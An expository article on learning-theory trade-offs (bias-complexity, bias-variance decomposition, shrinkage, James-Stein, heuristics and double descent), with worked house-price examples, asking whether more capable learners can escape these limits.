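# Trade-offs that limit every learner, and whether greater intelligence can escape them

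## What a learner is, and what counts as a trade-off

A learner is a procedure that takes in data and produces something useful about cases outside the data, such as a forecast, a rule for sorting photographs, or a new sentence. Machine learning and statistics study such procedures. Mathematicians have proved several theorems about the limits of learners and of reasoning systems more generally. The bias-variance decomposition splits a learner's average error into parts. The no-free-lunch theorems concern what a learner can achieve without assumptions about its problem. Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern what a fixed set of axioms can prove, and a newer family of results concerns programs that generate text.

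Writers on artificial intelligence often cite these theorems together as limits on any machine, however capable. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty such results and say they limit AI, "especially the super-intelligent one". Whether a more capable system could escape any of them depends on what each theorem assumes and on what "more capable" means.

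### Estimating a house price

An estate agent wants to price houses from their floor area and knows of four sales in the town: 60 square metres for £190,000, 80 for £230,000, 100 for £310,000 and 120 for £350,000. These four sales are the sample. The target is the true relation between area and price in that town. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can return, such as all straight lines. The loss is the score for a single mistake, which for prices is usually the squared gap between the estimate and the sale price. A learner that picks the line with the smallest average loss on the four sales returns price in thousands of pounds = 18 + 2.8 × area. This line misses two of the sales by £4,000 and the other two by £12,000.

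A learner with a larger hypothesis class, all cubic curves, can reduce its loss on the four sales to zero, because some cubic passes exactly through any four such points. Now a house of 140 square metres sells for £400,000. The line predicts £410,000. The cubic predicts £270,000, which is less than the 100-square-metre house sold for, and it predicts a negative price for a house of 160 square metres. The cubic fits the sample perfectly but generalises badly, meaning that it does badly on cases outside the sample. A third learner, which can only return a single price for every house, would choose the average of the four sales, also £270,000. It makes the same error on the new house, but because its hypothesis class is too small rather than too large.

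*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the standard formal version. A sample S is a list of pairs (x, y), where x describes a case and y is the right answer. The learner takes S and returns a rule h. The training error of h is its average loss over S. Its true error, or risk, is its expected loss on a new case from the source of S, which in the basic setting is an unknown probability distribution. The learner can compute the training error but not the risk, because it has access to neither the distribution nor the target.

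Their running example is a visitor to an island who tries to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. Suppose half the papayas are tasty. One possible rule gives the known result for every papaya already tasted and predicts "not tasty" for all others. Its training error is zero, but its true error is one half, however many papayas the visitor eats.

*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) treats a learner as a function that assigns a rule to every possible sample. The estate agent's method therefore includes the rule it would have returned if four other houses had sold, as well as the one it did return. Some learners, called generators, return new examples instead of a rule. A generator's target is a set, such as all the grammatical sentences of a language, and the generator generalises by producing members of the set that were not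 in the sample.

### Two ways to divide the error

The single-price learner fails because no rule in its hypothesis class predicts a higher price for a larger house. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the risk of the best rule in the class the approximation error, which more sales cannot reduce. The cubic learner's class contains a rule at least as good as the best line, since every straight line is also a (degenerate) cubic, but four sales are too few to find it. The gap between the risk of the chosen rule and the risk of the best rule in the class is the estimation error. A richer class can lower the approximation error but may raise the estimation error, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the bias-complexity trade-off.

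The price of a richer class can be modest. For a finite class that contains a perfect rule, they prove that a sample of size

m ≥ log(|H|/δ) / ε

is enough for any rule that fits the sample perfectly to have a true error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |H| is the number of rules in the class. With a thousand rules, 199 examples guarantee an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. With a million rules, 337 examples do. The bound says nothing about a class in which every rule is wrong.

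The bias-variance trade-off instead compares the results of one method across different samples. If many estate agents price the same house using the same method, but each works from a different four sales in the same town, their average estimate may miss the true price. That gap is the statistical bias. Their estimates also scatter around their own average, and that scatter is the variance. "Bias" here describes how the method behaves over repeated samples, whereas in "bias-complexity" it refers to the restriction to a class.

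People often treat the two trade-offs as one. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) shows how they relate for squared loss and a broad family of other losses. The bias has two components. One is the approximation error minus the part that even the best conceivable rule would incur. The other comes from the estimation error, which contributes to both bias and variance. The variance also includes the optimisation error, the extra risk a learner incurs when it fails to find the best-fitting rule in its class. For ordinary least squares, the method that produced the estate agent's line, both ways of dividing the error give the same numbers, which may be why the confusion is so common.

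A model can have a low bias even when it is too small to contain the right answer. Suppose the estate agents may use only rules with one price below some cut-off area and another price above it. No such rule can follow a steady rise in price. But the average of many such rules, each with its own cut-off, is a staircase with many steps, which can follow the rise quite well. Brown and Ali found this effect in decision trees (rules built from a series of yes-or-no splits) grown on an artificial problem. Past a depth of six splits, the bias fell to zero, although no tree in the class could match the target.

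### Identities, frontiers and impossibilities

In the philosophy of science, *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, by Matthewson and Weisberg, distinguishes three types of trade-off between the virtues of scientific models, such as generality and precision. Theorems about learners are more usefully grouped by what they rule out.

An accounting identity states that a total is the sum of its parts. In the most important case here, a learner's average squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance plus irreducible noise, the error that would remain even for someone who knew the target exactly. This identity holds for weak and strong learners alike, but it doesn't imply that one part must grow when another shrinks. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) explains that the decomposition does not prove the trade-off. Less bias would have to mean more variance if the total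 were fixed, but the formula doesn't fix the total, so it allows both to fall together.

The literature makes it easy to confuse the bias-variance trade-off with the bias-variance decomposition, which is an identity. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) first describes the trade-off as a tendency, in which lower variance "often" brings higher bias, then calls it "a fundamental identity" in the next sentence. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) combines the names as "decomposition/dilemma/tradeoff".

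A frontier is the stronger claim that, with given resources, one quantity improves only if another gets worse. Consider a spam filter that scores each message and blocks those above a threshold. With the scores fixed, it can catch more spam only by lowering the threshold, which also blocks more genuine mail. Better scores would let it catch more spam and block less genuine mail. A frontier therefore constrains a learner only while the learner's resources stay the same, and people usually disagree about how far extra resources would move the frontier.

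An impossibility result is a proof that no system of a certain kind can have all of several properties. Suppose two groups of borrowers default at different rates and a bank scores each borrower's risk imperfectly. If the scores are accurate within each group (of those scored at 30%, 30% default), then the average score must differ between the groups for defaulters, for non-defaulters, or for both. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, cite the fairness impossibility theorem as a reason why some standard of equal treatment often cannot be met. More data does not weaken such a result, though the result stops applying if one of its premises fails. One premise here is that the score is imperfect, so a more accurate score escapes the theorem only if it makes no mistakes at all.

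Brcic and Yampolskiy classify the fairness theorem under "trade-offs", which they explain with the phrase "you can't have it all". They put Gödel's theorems under deduction and the no-free-lunch theorems under induction. This classification groups results by the mechanism behind them, but it doesn't show how much each result rules out.

### Bias, consistency and completeness

Three words in this subject carry several unrelated meanings.

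| Word | Meaning | Unambiguous name |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The learner's average answer over repeated samples misses the truth | Statistical bias |
| Bias | The learner prefers one rule to another when the data fit both | Inductive bias |
| Bias | A system treats people in different groups unequally, usually unfairly | Social bias |
| Consistency | A formal system (axioms plus mechanical rules of inference) never proves both a statement and its negation | Logical consistency |
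| Consistency | An estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows | Convergence |
| Consistency | A rule agrees with every case in the sample | Fit to the sample |
| Consistency | Everything a generator outputs belongs to the target set | Validity |
| Consistency | A system gives the same answer to the same question twice | Repeatability |
| Completeness | A formal system proves or refutes every statement in its language | Logical completeness |
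| Completeness | A generator eventually covers every member of the target set | Full breadth |

The three biases can occur separately. A learner that considers only straight lines has a strong inductive bias, but if prices in the town do rise in a straight line, the least-squares estimate has no statistical bias. If buyers in that town have long paid less for houses in one ethnic group's neighbourhood, a learner that also considers location may predict those lower prices with perfect accuracy, and so have a social bias but no statistical bias. Waters and Honenberger suggest that the uses of "bias" share the idea of a broken symmetry, as in a biased coin, and that a broken symmetry is not in itself a fault. Inductive bias is the clearest example, because a learner that treated all rules fitting the data as equal would have no basis for choosing among them.

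"Consistency" causes more trouble because its senses can conflict. Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of inductive bias, which Gordon and DesJardins quote, covers any basis for preferring one generalisation to another apart from "strict consistency with the instances", by which he meant fit to the sample. The papaya rule that memorises verdicts is consistent in Mitchell's sense but not in the statistician's, because its estimates never converge on the truth. It is also perfectly repeatable, which is a third sense of the word.

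### What "greater intelligence" could mean

Brcic and Yampolskiy borrow a definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". This describes the estate agent's position well enough, but it doesn't specify which shortage a more intelligent learner would overcome, and what the theorems imply depends on which one it is. At least six different improvements could count as greater intelligence.

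Three of these improvements each affect one of the parts into which Brown and Ali divide a learner's risk. More data can reduce the estimation error, and with four hundred sales the cubic learner would probably do well. More computation can reduce the optimisation error, because the learner can search longer for the rule that fits best. A larger model can reduce the approximation error, because it gives the learner a larger hypothesis class. The improvements interact, so a larger model with the same four sales may well do worse.

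A fourth is a better prior, meaning better assumptions before any data arrive. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David observe that the ideal hypothesis class would contain only the best possible rule, but that anyone able to pick that class would already know the distribution and have nothing to learn. Actual priors are more modest, such as the visitor's guess that tasty papayas, like other tasty fruit, fall within some middling range of colour and softness. The theory does not guarantee that such a guess is correct. Sterkenburg stresses that its guarantees are relative to the hypothesis class, so the learner is assured only of a rule nearly as good as the best in the class, which may still be a poor rule.

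A program that derives theorems from fixed axioms will print more theorems if it runs longer, but running longer doesn't change which statements it could ever prove from those axioms. To enlarge that set, someone or something has to add an axiom or a rule of inference, and there must be some reason to trust the addition.

The last candidate is a different kind of feedback. The estate agent sees only the houses that happen to sell, but another learner might choose a house and ask what it would fetch. Similarly, a generator that has seen only grammatical sentences might also receive ungrammatical ones, labelled as such. Both learners can benefit without becoming any cleverer. They face a different problem, and a theorem about learners that only observe examples may not apply to them.

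## The bias-variance decomposition

The bias-variance decomposition is a formula that relates a learner's total error to its statistical bias and variance. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) derives it for any method that predicts a number from data and is evaluated by squared error.

### The derivation

Houses of 100 square metres sell for different prices because they differ in condition, street and so on. We write y for the price of the next such house and m for the average price of all such houses. A learner works from a sample D of N past sales and returns an estimate f(D). Chance affects both which house comes up for sale next and which N houses happened to sell before. The derivation averages over one of these at a time.

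Start by holding the sample fixed and averaging over y. The gap between price and estimate is (y − m) + (m − f(D)), and its square is

(y − f(D))² = (y − m)² + (m − f(D))² + 2(y − m)(m − f(D))

With the sample fixed, m − f(D) is a fixed number. The other factor, y − m, averages to zero because m is the average of y. The last term therefore drops out, leaving the average of (y − m)², plus (m − f(D))². The first of these is the irreducible noise, which depends on neither the sample nor the learner.

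Now average over all the samples of N sales that the town could have produced. Let f̄ be the learner's average estimate over those samples. The gap f(D) − m is (f(D) − f̄) + (f̄ − m). Here f̄ − m is a fixed number and f(D) − f̄ averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes again:

expected squared error = (f̄ − m)² + average of (f(D) − f̄)² + average of (y − m)²

= bias² + variance + irreducible noise

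The derivation holds however the learner works, as long as the next sale is independent of the sales in the sample and the averages are finite.

For example, suppose m is 300 (in thousands of pounds) and four equally likely samples lead to estimates of 290, 300, 320 and 330. The average estimate is 310, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The estimates differ from their average by 20, 10, 10 and 20, which gives a variance of 250. The squared errors relative to m are 100, 0, 400 and 900, and their average is 350, the sum of the squared bias and the variance. If prices of such houses also scatter around 300 with a variance of 225, the expected squared error on the next sale is 350 + 225 = 575.

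The analysis so far covers houses of one size. A method can be unbiased for small houses but badly biased for large ones. To score a learner overall, we average again over sizes, weighting each by how often it occurs.

How much error is irreducible depends on what the learner observes. Geman and colleagues note that the digits of a binary string determine whether it contains an odd number of ones, so that problem has no noise, whereas a recorded speech sound may be ambiguous. Differences in condition cause part of the scatter among houses of the same size, so an agent can reduce the noise by recording each house's condition as well as its floor area, but not by making cleverer use of floor area alone.

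### Shrinking an estimate

Suppose house prices in the town rise by 1% a year on average, and single years scatter around that figure with a variance of 4. An agent wants to know the long-run figure and has four years of records. The mean of the four is unbiased, and its variance is 4/4 = 1, so its expected squared error is 1. (Predicting next year's rise, as opposed to the long-run average, would add the noise of 4 to every error in this example.)

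A more cautious agent multiplies the sample mean by some number c between 0 and 1, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The estimate now averages c instead of 1, so its squared bias is (1 − c)². Multiplying by c also multiplies the variance by c². The error is therefore

(1 − c)² + c²

At c = 1 the expected error is 1. At c = 0.5 it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the agent who halves the sample mean has half the expected error of the unbiased agent, who reports it unchanged. An agent who ignores the records and always answers "zero" also has an expected error of 1.

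If the true mean is θ and the sample mean has variance v, the error is (1 − c)²θ² + c²v. This is smallest when c = θ²/(θ² + v).

| True yearly rise | Years of records | Best c | Error at best c | Error at c = 0.5 | Error of the unbiased mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.96 | 0.038 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 6.5 | 1 |

With a hundred years of records, shrinkage barely helps, since even the ideal c lowers the error only from 0.04 to about 0.038. An agent who still halved the mean would have more than six times the error of one who used the mean unchanged.

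If prices really rise by 5% a year, as in the last row, halving the mean of four years produces a large error of 6.5, nearly all of it squared bias. The best c depends on the true mean, which the agent doesn't know. With four years of records, halving reduces the error only if the true figure lies within about 1.7 percentage points of zero, so an agent who halves is assuming that prices change slowly. Waters and Honenberger make the general point that a bias helps only if its direction, type and amount suit the case. With more data, the unbiased estimate becomes good enough that the agent has little reason to halve it.

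### The James-Stein estimator

When the noise follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and there is only one number to estimate, no method beats the sample mean at every possible true value. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that this is no longer true when there are three or more numbers to estimate together, and in 1961 he and Willard James published an estimator that beats the sample mean at every possible true value.

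Suppose the agent follows ten towns, each with its own true growth rate and four years of independent records. Each town's sample mean has variance 1, so the ten together have a total expected squared error of 10. The James-Stein estimator multiplies all ten sample means by the same factor,

1 − (p − 2)/S

where p is the number of towns and S is the sum of the squares of the ten sample means. If S is 40, the factor is 1 − 8/40 = 0.8. If S is 400, it is 0.98. Sample means that lie far from zero therefore barely move, which protects the agent from the disaster in the last row of the table.

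The total expected error of this estimator is below 10 whatever the ten true rates are. It is 2 if every true rate is zero, about 6.2 if every town grows by 1% a year, and about 9.75 if every town grows by 5%. Halving each of the ten means would give an error of 65 in the last case.

Part of the explanation is that noise pushes sample means outwards. On average, S exceeds the sum of the squared true rates by 10, so pulling the estimates inwards corrects an overshoot. With several towns, the agent can estimate the size of the overshoot from the data, though proving that three towns are enough requires a longer argument.

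The guarantee covers only the expected total error, so a town that grows unusually fast may get a worse estimate than its own records would have given. The agent can shrink the estimates towards any set of values chosen beforehand, not just zero. A good guess at those values brings a larger gain, and even a bad one can't raise the expected total error above that of the unbiased method.

### Whether one term must rise when the other falls

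In the shrinkage example, less bias means more variance when c is between 0 and 1. But the identity allows both terms to fall together, and outside that range they can. At c = 1.5, with the true mean at 1 and four years of records, the squared bias is 0.25 and the variance is 2.25. Lowering c to 1 removes the bias and cuts the variance to 1, though no sensible agent would start from c = 1.5.

More useful improvements reduce variance without increasing bias. Quadrupling the number of records cuts the variance of the plain mean to a quarter and leaves its bias at zero. A neural network's answer usually depends on both the sample and the random numbers from which its training starts. Averaging many networks that start from different random numbers takes more computation, but it removes most of the variance that comes from the starting point and leaves the bias unchanged.

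Geman and colleagues claim only that there is "often" a trade-off, because learners usually reduce variance by smoothing, which combines nearby examples. Smoothing evens out chance variations in a particular sample but also blurs any sharp peaks and valleys in the target. Proving that the trade-off always holds requires extra assumptions about the learner and the problem. Later researchers have proved lower bounds on variance under such assumptions, and have also found very large models whose error falls again as they grow.

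### Losses other than squared error

Both steps of the derivation work because the cross term in the square averages to zero. Most other losses lack this property, but some have a similar decomposition. One is logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Its expected value also splits into noise, bias and variance terms, but the "average" forecast in the formula is the geometric mean of the forecast probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Squared loss and logarithmic loss both come from the Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that can be split in this way.

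Variance always adds to the error under squared loss, but under right-or-wrong scoring, which counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it reduces the error whenever the most common prediction is wrong. Suppose 40% of the possible training samples produce a filter that catches a particular spam message. The error rate on that message is 60%, and the most common prediction is "not spam". Removing the variance, so that every sample leads to the most common prediction, raises the error rate to 100%. If 60% of the samples had produced a filter that caught the message, the same change would have cut the error rate from 40% to zero.

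Researchers have nevertheless proposed several ways to divide the error. One sets the bias to 1 when the most common verdict is wrong and then subtracts the share of samples that lead to a different verdict, which for the spam message gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Another uses the probabilities of the verdicts and gives a squared bias of 0.36 and a variance of 0.24, which also add up to 0.6. Researchers don't agree on which to use, so a claim that a classifier's mistakes are "mostly variance" means little without the definition used.

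### Neural networks in 1992

Geman and colleagues avoided this problem by coding classes as numbers and measuring squared error. In one task, a sine curve divides a rectangle, and the learner must return 0.9 for points above the curve and −0.9 for points below it. Because they chose the target themselves, they could draw 100 training sets of 100 points, train on each set, and calculate the bias and variance directly.

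They first tried nearest-neighbour learners, which answer with the average of the k closest training points. Raising k increased the bias and reduced the variance. The best k was two or three with clean labels, and eight or nine when they made the labels near the curve ambiguous. Noisier labels also favoured more biased neural networks. The best network had 15 hidden units (the units between its input and its output) on the clean task and only one on the ambiguous task.

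The results on handwritten digits were less clear. Geman and colleagues used 1,200 digits from 12 people, with 200 in each training set, and flipped each pixel between black and white with a probability of 0.2 to make the task harder. Bias mostly fell and variance mostly rose as they added hidden units, but variance dipped in the largest networks, which had up to 24. They attributed the dip to incomplete convergence and perhaps to stopping training early. Stopping early could reduce error, since a network with four hidden units made its smallest error after about 100 rounds of training, although its fit to the training data kept improving.

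Their conclusion went well beyond these experiments. They argued that a learner flexible enough for any task has high variance, which only a very large sample can reduce. For a task like reading any legible character, in any style, size or lighting, they thought a large enough sample "exists only in theory". Faster hardware would not supply the missing examples, so designers would have to build in the right biases, such as a representation of images that already ignores irrelevant differences.

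They compared two nearest-neighbour learners on the clean digits. One compared images pixel by pixel. The other measured how much it would have to deform one image to match another, and counted a simple shift as no difference. The deformation measure gave clearly better results than either the pixel comparison or a neural network. A bias of this kind does little harm as long as the learner can still return a rule close to the target.

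Geman and colleagues were too pessimistic in thinking it unfeasible to learn general object recognition from examples. Networks trained on very large collections of photographs now recognize objects well. Their view that a learner needs some bias has held up better. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied rules that assign a yes or a no to each of 128 possible inputs. They trained learners on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among all the rules that fitted the training inputs did no better than chance on the test inputs.

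Neural networks did far better when the target rule was simple. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to an inbuilt preference for simple rules, strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex ones. When they weakened this preference by drawing the network's initial weights from a wider range, the network made more errors on simple targets. It did poorly on very complex targets whether the preference was strong or weak. These results support Geman and colleagues on the need for bias, but not their claim that designers must tailor it to each problem, because the same general preference helped with many different simple rules.

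### Simple rules and small samples

In psychology, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the decomposition to defend human rules of thumb. They argue that these rules can be more accurate than methods that use more information, even when gathering and processing the extra information would take no effort. The usual justification for such rules is instead that they save effort but lose some accuracy.

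Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger and knows a few facts about each, such as whether it has a football team in the top league. The person goes through these facts, or cues, in order of how reliable each has been by itself, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and picks the city which that cue suggests is larger. The rule ignores the remaining cues and any overlap among the cues.

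Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Multiple regression, which weights every cue, fitted the known data best. Take-the-best predicted new data more accurately, although it used only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. On the city task, it also beat a nearest-neighbour learner and two decision-tree programs at every sample size. The complex methods did better on large samples in an earlier test by other researchers, but that test scored them partly on their training cases.

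A similar example comes from investment. Fourteen methods for choosing the best portfolio each relied on estimates from ten years of share data. Dividing the money equally among the available funds, which requires no data, ranked first of the fifteen methods on one measure of return and fifth on another. None of the other fourteen consistently earned better returns than equal division.

The decomposition shows where such advantages come from. In a simulation with 30 noisy temperature readings from a cubic curve, a quadratic predicted better than a polynomial of degree ten. The quadratic is biased because it can't match the curve, but its variance is much smaller than that of the degree-ten polynomial, which can match it.

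Take-the-best is a different case. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that orders the cues to account for their overlap. Take-the-best predicted better in one artificial environment and worse in another, and it had no statistical bias in either. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both. In this case, then, the "biased minds" of their subtitle have an inductive bias. They ignore how cues relate, and they benefit because doing so often lowers variance.

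Other psychologists doubt that people use these rules. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Newell, Weston and Shanks found in 2003 that only a third of their participants followed every part of take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the test required agreement in at least 90% of cases, and that in one of the two experiments participants followed each part of the rule between 75% and 89% of the time. They say a fair test would compare the rule with rival models. Their reply is reasonable, but it concerns how people think and doesn't affect how accurate the rule is.

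A more serious objection to the claim about accuracy is that ignoring information is a bet on the environment, just as shrinkage is a bet on the true mean. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that this bet can fail. They suggest that memory, feedback and the structure of the task guide people towards a suitable rule, but admit that the process is far from fully understood. They point out that the learning curves of two methods can cross, so a simple rule that is more accurate than its rival with thirty cases may be less accurate with three thousand.

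## Whether very large models escape the bias-variance trade-off

Textbooks long drew the trade-off as a U-shaped curve of a learner's error on new cases against the size of its model, with high bias on the left, high variance on the right and the best model at the bottom. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes the usual conclusion from a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

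By then, designers of neural networks were routinely ignoring this advice. They trained networks with more parameters (adjustable numbers) than examples until the fit was perfect, and the networks still predicted well on new examples. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed that these networks could fit their training examples perfectly even with every label replaced by a random one, so the networks were not restricted to a small hypothesis class.

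### Error that falls twice

Belkin and colleagues proposed that the U is only the left part of a longer curve. As a model grows, its error falls and then rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, the size at which it first becomes able to fit its training data exactly. Beyond that size the error falls again, often below the bottom of the U. They called this double descent. The cubic in the house-price example is at the threshold because it has four coefficients and there are four sales.

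Their clearest experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits. The model computed N features of each image from randomly drawn formulas and learned only how much weight to give each feature. When many sets of weights fitted the data equally well, it used the set with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution. For small N, the test error fell and then rose as features were added, following the familiar U. At N = 10,000, the model could not classify new digits. With more features, it soon did better than at the bottom of the U, and it did best in the limit of infinitely many features.

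They found a similar curve for an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The network has ten outputs for each digit, so it must match 40,000 numbers. The threshold did appear at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The drop in variance that Geman and colleagues saw in their largest networks in 1992 may have been an early sign of the same effect.

One perfect fit can be better than another because it is smoother. Belkin and colleagues fitted two models to the same ten points, one with 40 random features and one with 4,000. Both curves pass through every point, but the larger model's curve is smoother, and the norm of its weights (suitably scaled) is 159 instead of 695. The larger model has more possible perfect fits, including smoother ones, and the minimum-norm rule selects a smooth one. The gain therefore depends on an inductive bias that suits the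 problem. A learner that chose at random among all perfect fits, like the one Mingard and colleagues tested, would not get this benefit from a larger model.

Nakkiran and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2019 for much deeper networks, which classified small photographs or translated text. The peak was more pronounced when some of the training photographs had wrong labels. They also found that error could rise and then fall again while a single network was being trained. For some model sizes, training on four times as much data made predictions worse.

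Researchers studied double descent before it had that name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from as early as 1989, when Vallet and colleagues studied how a minimum-norm method learns yes-or-no rules. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked the effect because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, or used smoothing methods that hide the peak.

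Not every large network is past the threshold. A network might need about a billion parameters to reach it on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand categories. Belkin and colleagues noted that many networks people used on ImageNet were smaller, and thought the old U-shaped curve described those networks better.

### Minimum-norm regression

Linear regression is simple enough to show where the peak and the second descent come from. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out its error exactly. (This is the same Hastie who co-wrote the textbook.)

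Suppose there are n examples, each with p independent features of mean zero and variance one. The right answer for each example is a weighted sum of its features plus noise of variance σ², and r² is the sum of the squared true weights. The learner uses least squares, and if several sets of weights fit equally well, it takes the minimum-norm set. Gradient descent, the standard method of training by small corrections, arrives at this set without an added rule if all the weights start at zero.

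The error is worst near the threshold because only one line or curve the model can produce fits the data perfectly, and it may be absurd. A straight line has two coefficients, so it is at the threshold when it is fitted to two sales. Suppose a house of 100 square metres sells for £300,000 and one of 101 square metres sells for £310,000, mostly because the second has a nicer kitchen. The line through both points rises by £10,000 per square metre, so it predicts a price of £500,000 for a house of 120 square metres.

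A learner with many more features than examples can spread the weight thinly across the features. In the extreme case of a single example with p features, the minimum-norm solution matches the one answer by giving each feature a small share of the weight. A new case has unrelated feature values, so the features' contributions mostly cancel out. Noise in the training answer therefore adds a variance of only about σ²/p to the new prediction. The signal cancels out too, so the prediction is always close to zero, which gives the learner high bias along with its low variance.

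Let g = p/n be the number of features per example. As n and p grow together, the expected squared error above the noise floor approaches

σ²g/(1 − g) when g < 1

r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) when g > 1

Below the threshold, the bias is zero, so all of the error is variance. Above it, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Here are the values for σ² = 1 and r² = 5.

| Features per example (g) | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Total error with the best ridge penalty |
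|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Past the threshold, variance falls and bias rises. Their sum falls to a minimum of 3.47 at about g = 1.8, then climbs slowly towards 5, the error of a learner that always predicts zero. So the error in this example descends a second time, but it never gets as low as it is at g = 0.5.

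The last column shows ridge regression, a form of shrinkage that penalizes large weights and so accepts an imperfect fit to the training data. With the best penalty, there is no peak. The peak therefore comes from requiring a perfect fit, not from a lack of information in the data.

To calculate the bias and variance in the table, Hastie and colleagues keep the features of the training examples fixed and redraw only the noise. If the features are redrawn as well, as in the definition of variance used so far, part of the bias counts as variance. At g = 2, the bias is then 1.25 instead of 2.5, and the variance is 2.25 instead of 1. The total is the same, and in this example the variance still falls as g rises past the threshold.

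Second, each row of the table is a slightly different problem, since the true rule always uses all p features. With p fixed at 1,000, so that only the amount of data changes, the error is 3.5 with 500 examples, 9.5 with 900, and 1 with 2,000. Going from 500 to 900 examples nearly triples the error. Nakkiran and colleagues also saw more data increase error in neural networks. A suitable ridge penalty would prevent the increase here.

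### When the larger model wins

In practice, a small model usually leaves out something relevant, so adding features can reduce bias. Hastie and colleagues account for this by letting the learner see only some of the features that matter. In the example here, σ² is still 1, r² is still 5, and the share of the signal that the learner can't see is assumed to be 1/(1 + g)², which is a quarter at g = 1 and a ninth at g = 2.

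Now the curve has the full double-descent shape. The error starts at 5 with no features, falls to about 4.59 at g = 0.2, rises without limit as g approaches 1, and then falls to about 4.09 at g = 2.75, so the larger model is better. For a while past the threshold, both bias and variance fall as the model grows. Ridge regression does better still, with an error of about 3.24 at its best size, which is close to g = 1, where the minimum-norm solution does worst.

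In some problems, the largest model is best. Suppose a few hidden factors, such as a house's size and quality, determine its price, and every recorded feature is a noisy measurement of those factors. Each new feature then adds information about the same factors, and with enough features the measurement noise averages out. For natural choices of the settings, Hastie and colleagues find that the error keeps falling past the threshold as the model grows. With very many features, the best ridge penalty in this setup shrinks to zero, so it is best to fit the training data perfectly.

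These results may carry over to only some neural networks. Hastie and colleagues point out that some very wide networks barely change their internal weights during training, so they behave much like linear models with random features. But most useful networks learn their features from the data, which Hastie and colleagues accept could significantly change the results.

### Measured variance and effective parameters

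Other researchers measured bias and variance directly in trained networks. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), by Brady Neal and colleagues, reports that both can fall as a network gets wider. In 2020 Yang and colleagues found a more specific pattern in image classifiers: bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose and then fell. The sum of the two can have one descent or two, depending on which part is larger. This explains why many people who train large networks never see a peak. (The variance here is across networks trained on different samples or from different starting points, not across repeated answers from one trained model.)

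These measurements contradict the old claim that variance must keep rising with the number of parameters. In 2023 Curth and colleagues argued that the number of parameters was the wrong thing to plot. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for decision trees. They enlarged the model first by adding leaves to a single tree until it could fit the training data perfectly, and then by averaging more and more trees. Averaging trees reduces variance, just as averaging networks does. On Curth and colleagues' account, the second descent begins where the experimenters switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and the interpolation threshold has no special role.

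Curth and colleagues suggested counting effective parameters instead. In linear regression, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers, and noise in those answers adds variance to the prediction in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. Their count is the average of this sum over new cases, multiplied by n. For a model with few features, the result is close to the actual number of parameters. Because σ² = 1 in the table above, the effective number of parameters is the variance column multiplied by n.

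By this count, a model with ten features per example has only n/9 effective parameters, the same as a model with one feature for every ten examples. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against effective parameters, the double-descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression returned to the traditional shape. They did not extend this claim to deep networks.

The effective parameter count corrects the mistaken assumption that a model with more parameters is always more sensitive to its sample. However, the count is partly a measure of variance, so it is not surprising that variance rises with it. In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson took a similar view of deep learning as a whole, arguing that double descent is not unique to neural networks and that a very flexible model can generalise well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions.

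### Bounds that hold for every method

None of this shows that a learner can reduce both bias and variance without limit. In *On Lower Bounds for the Bias-Variance Trade-Off*, Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020) ask whether any method could avoid the trade-off on a given problem. They start from Geman and colleagues' claim that the trade-off applies to every method that makes few assumptions about its target, including neural networks. They prove versions of this claim for several standard problems.

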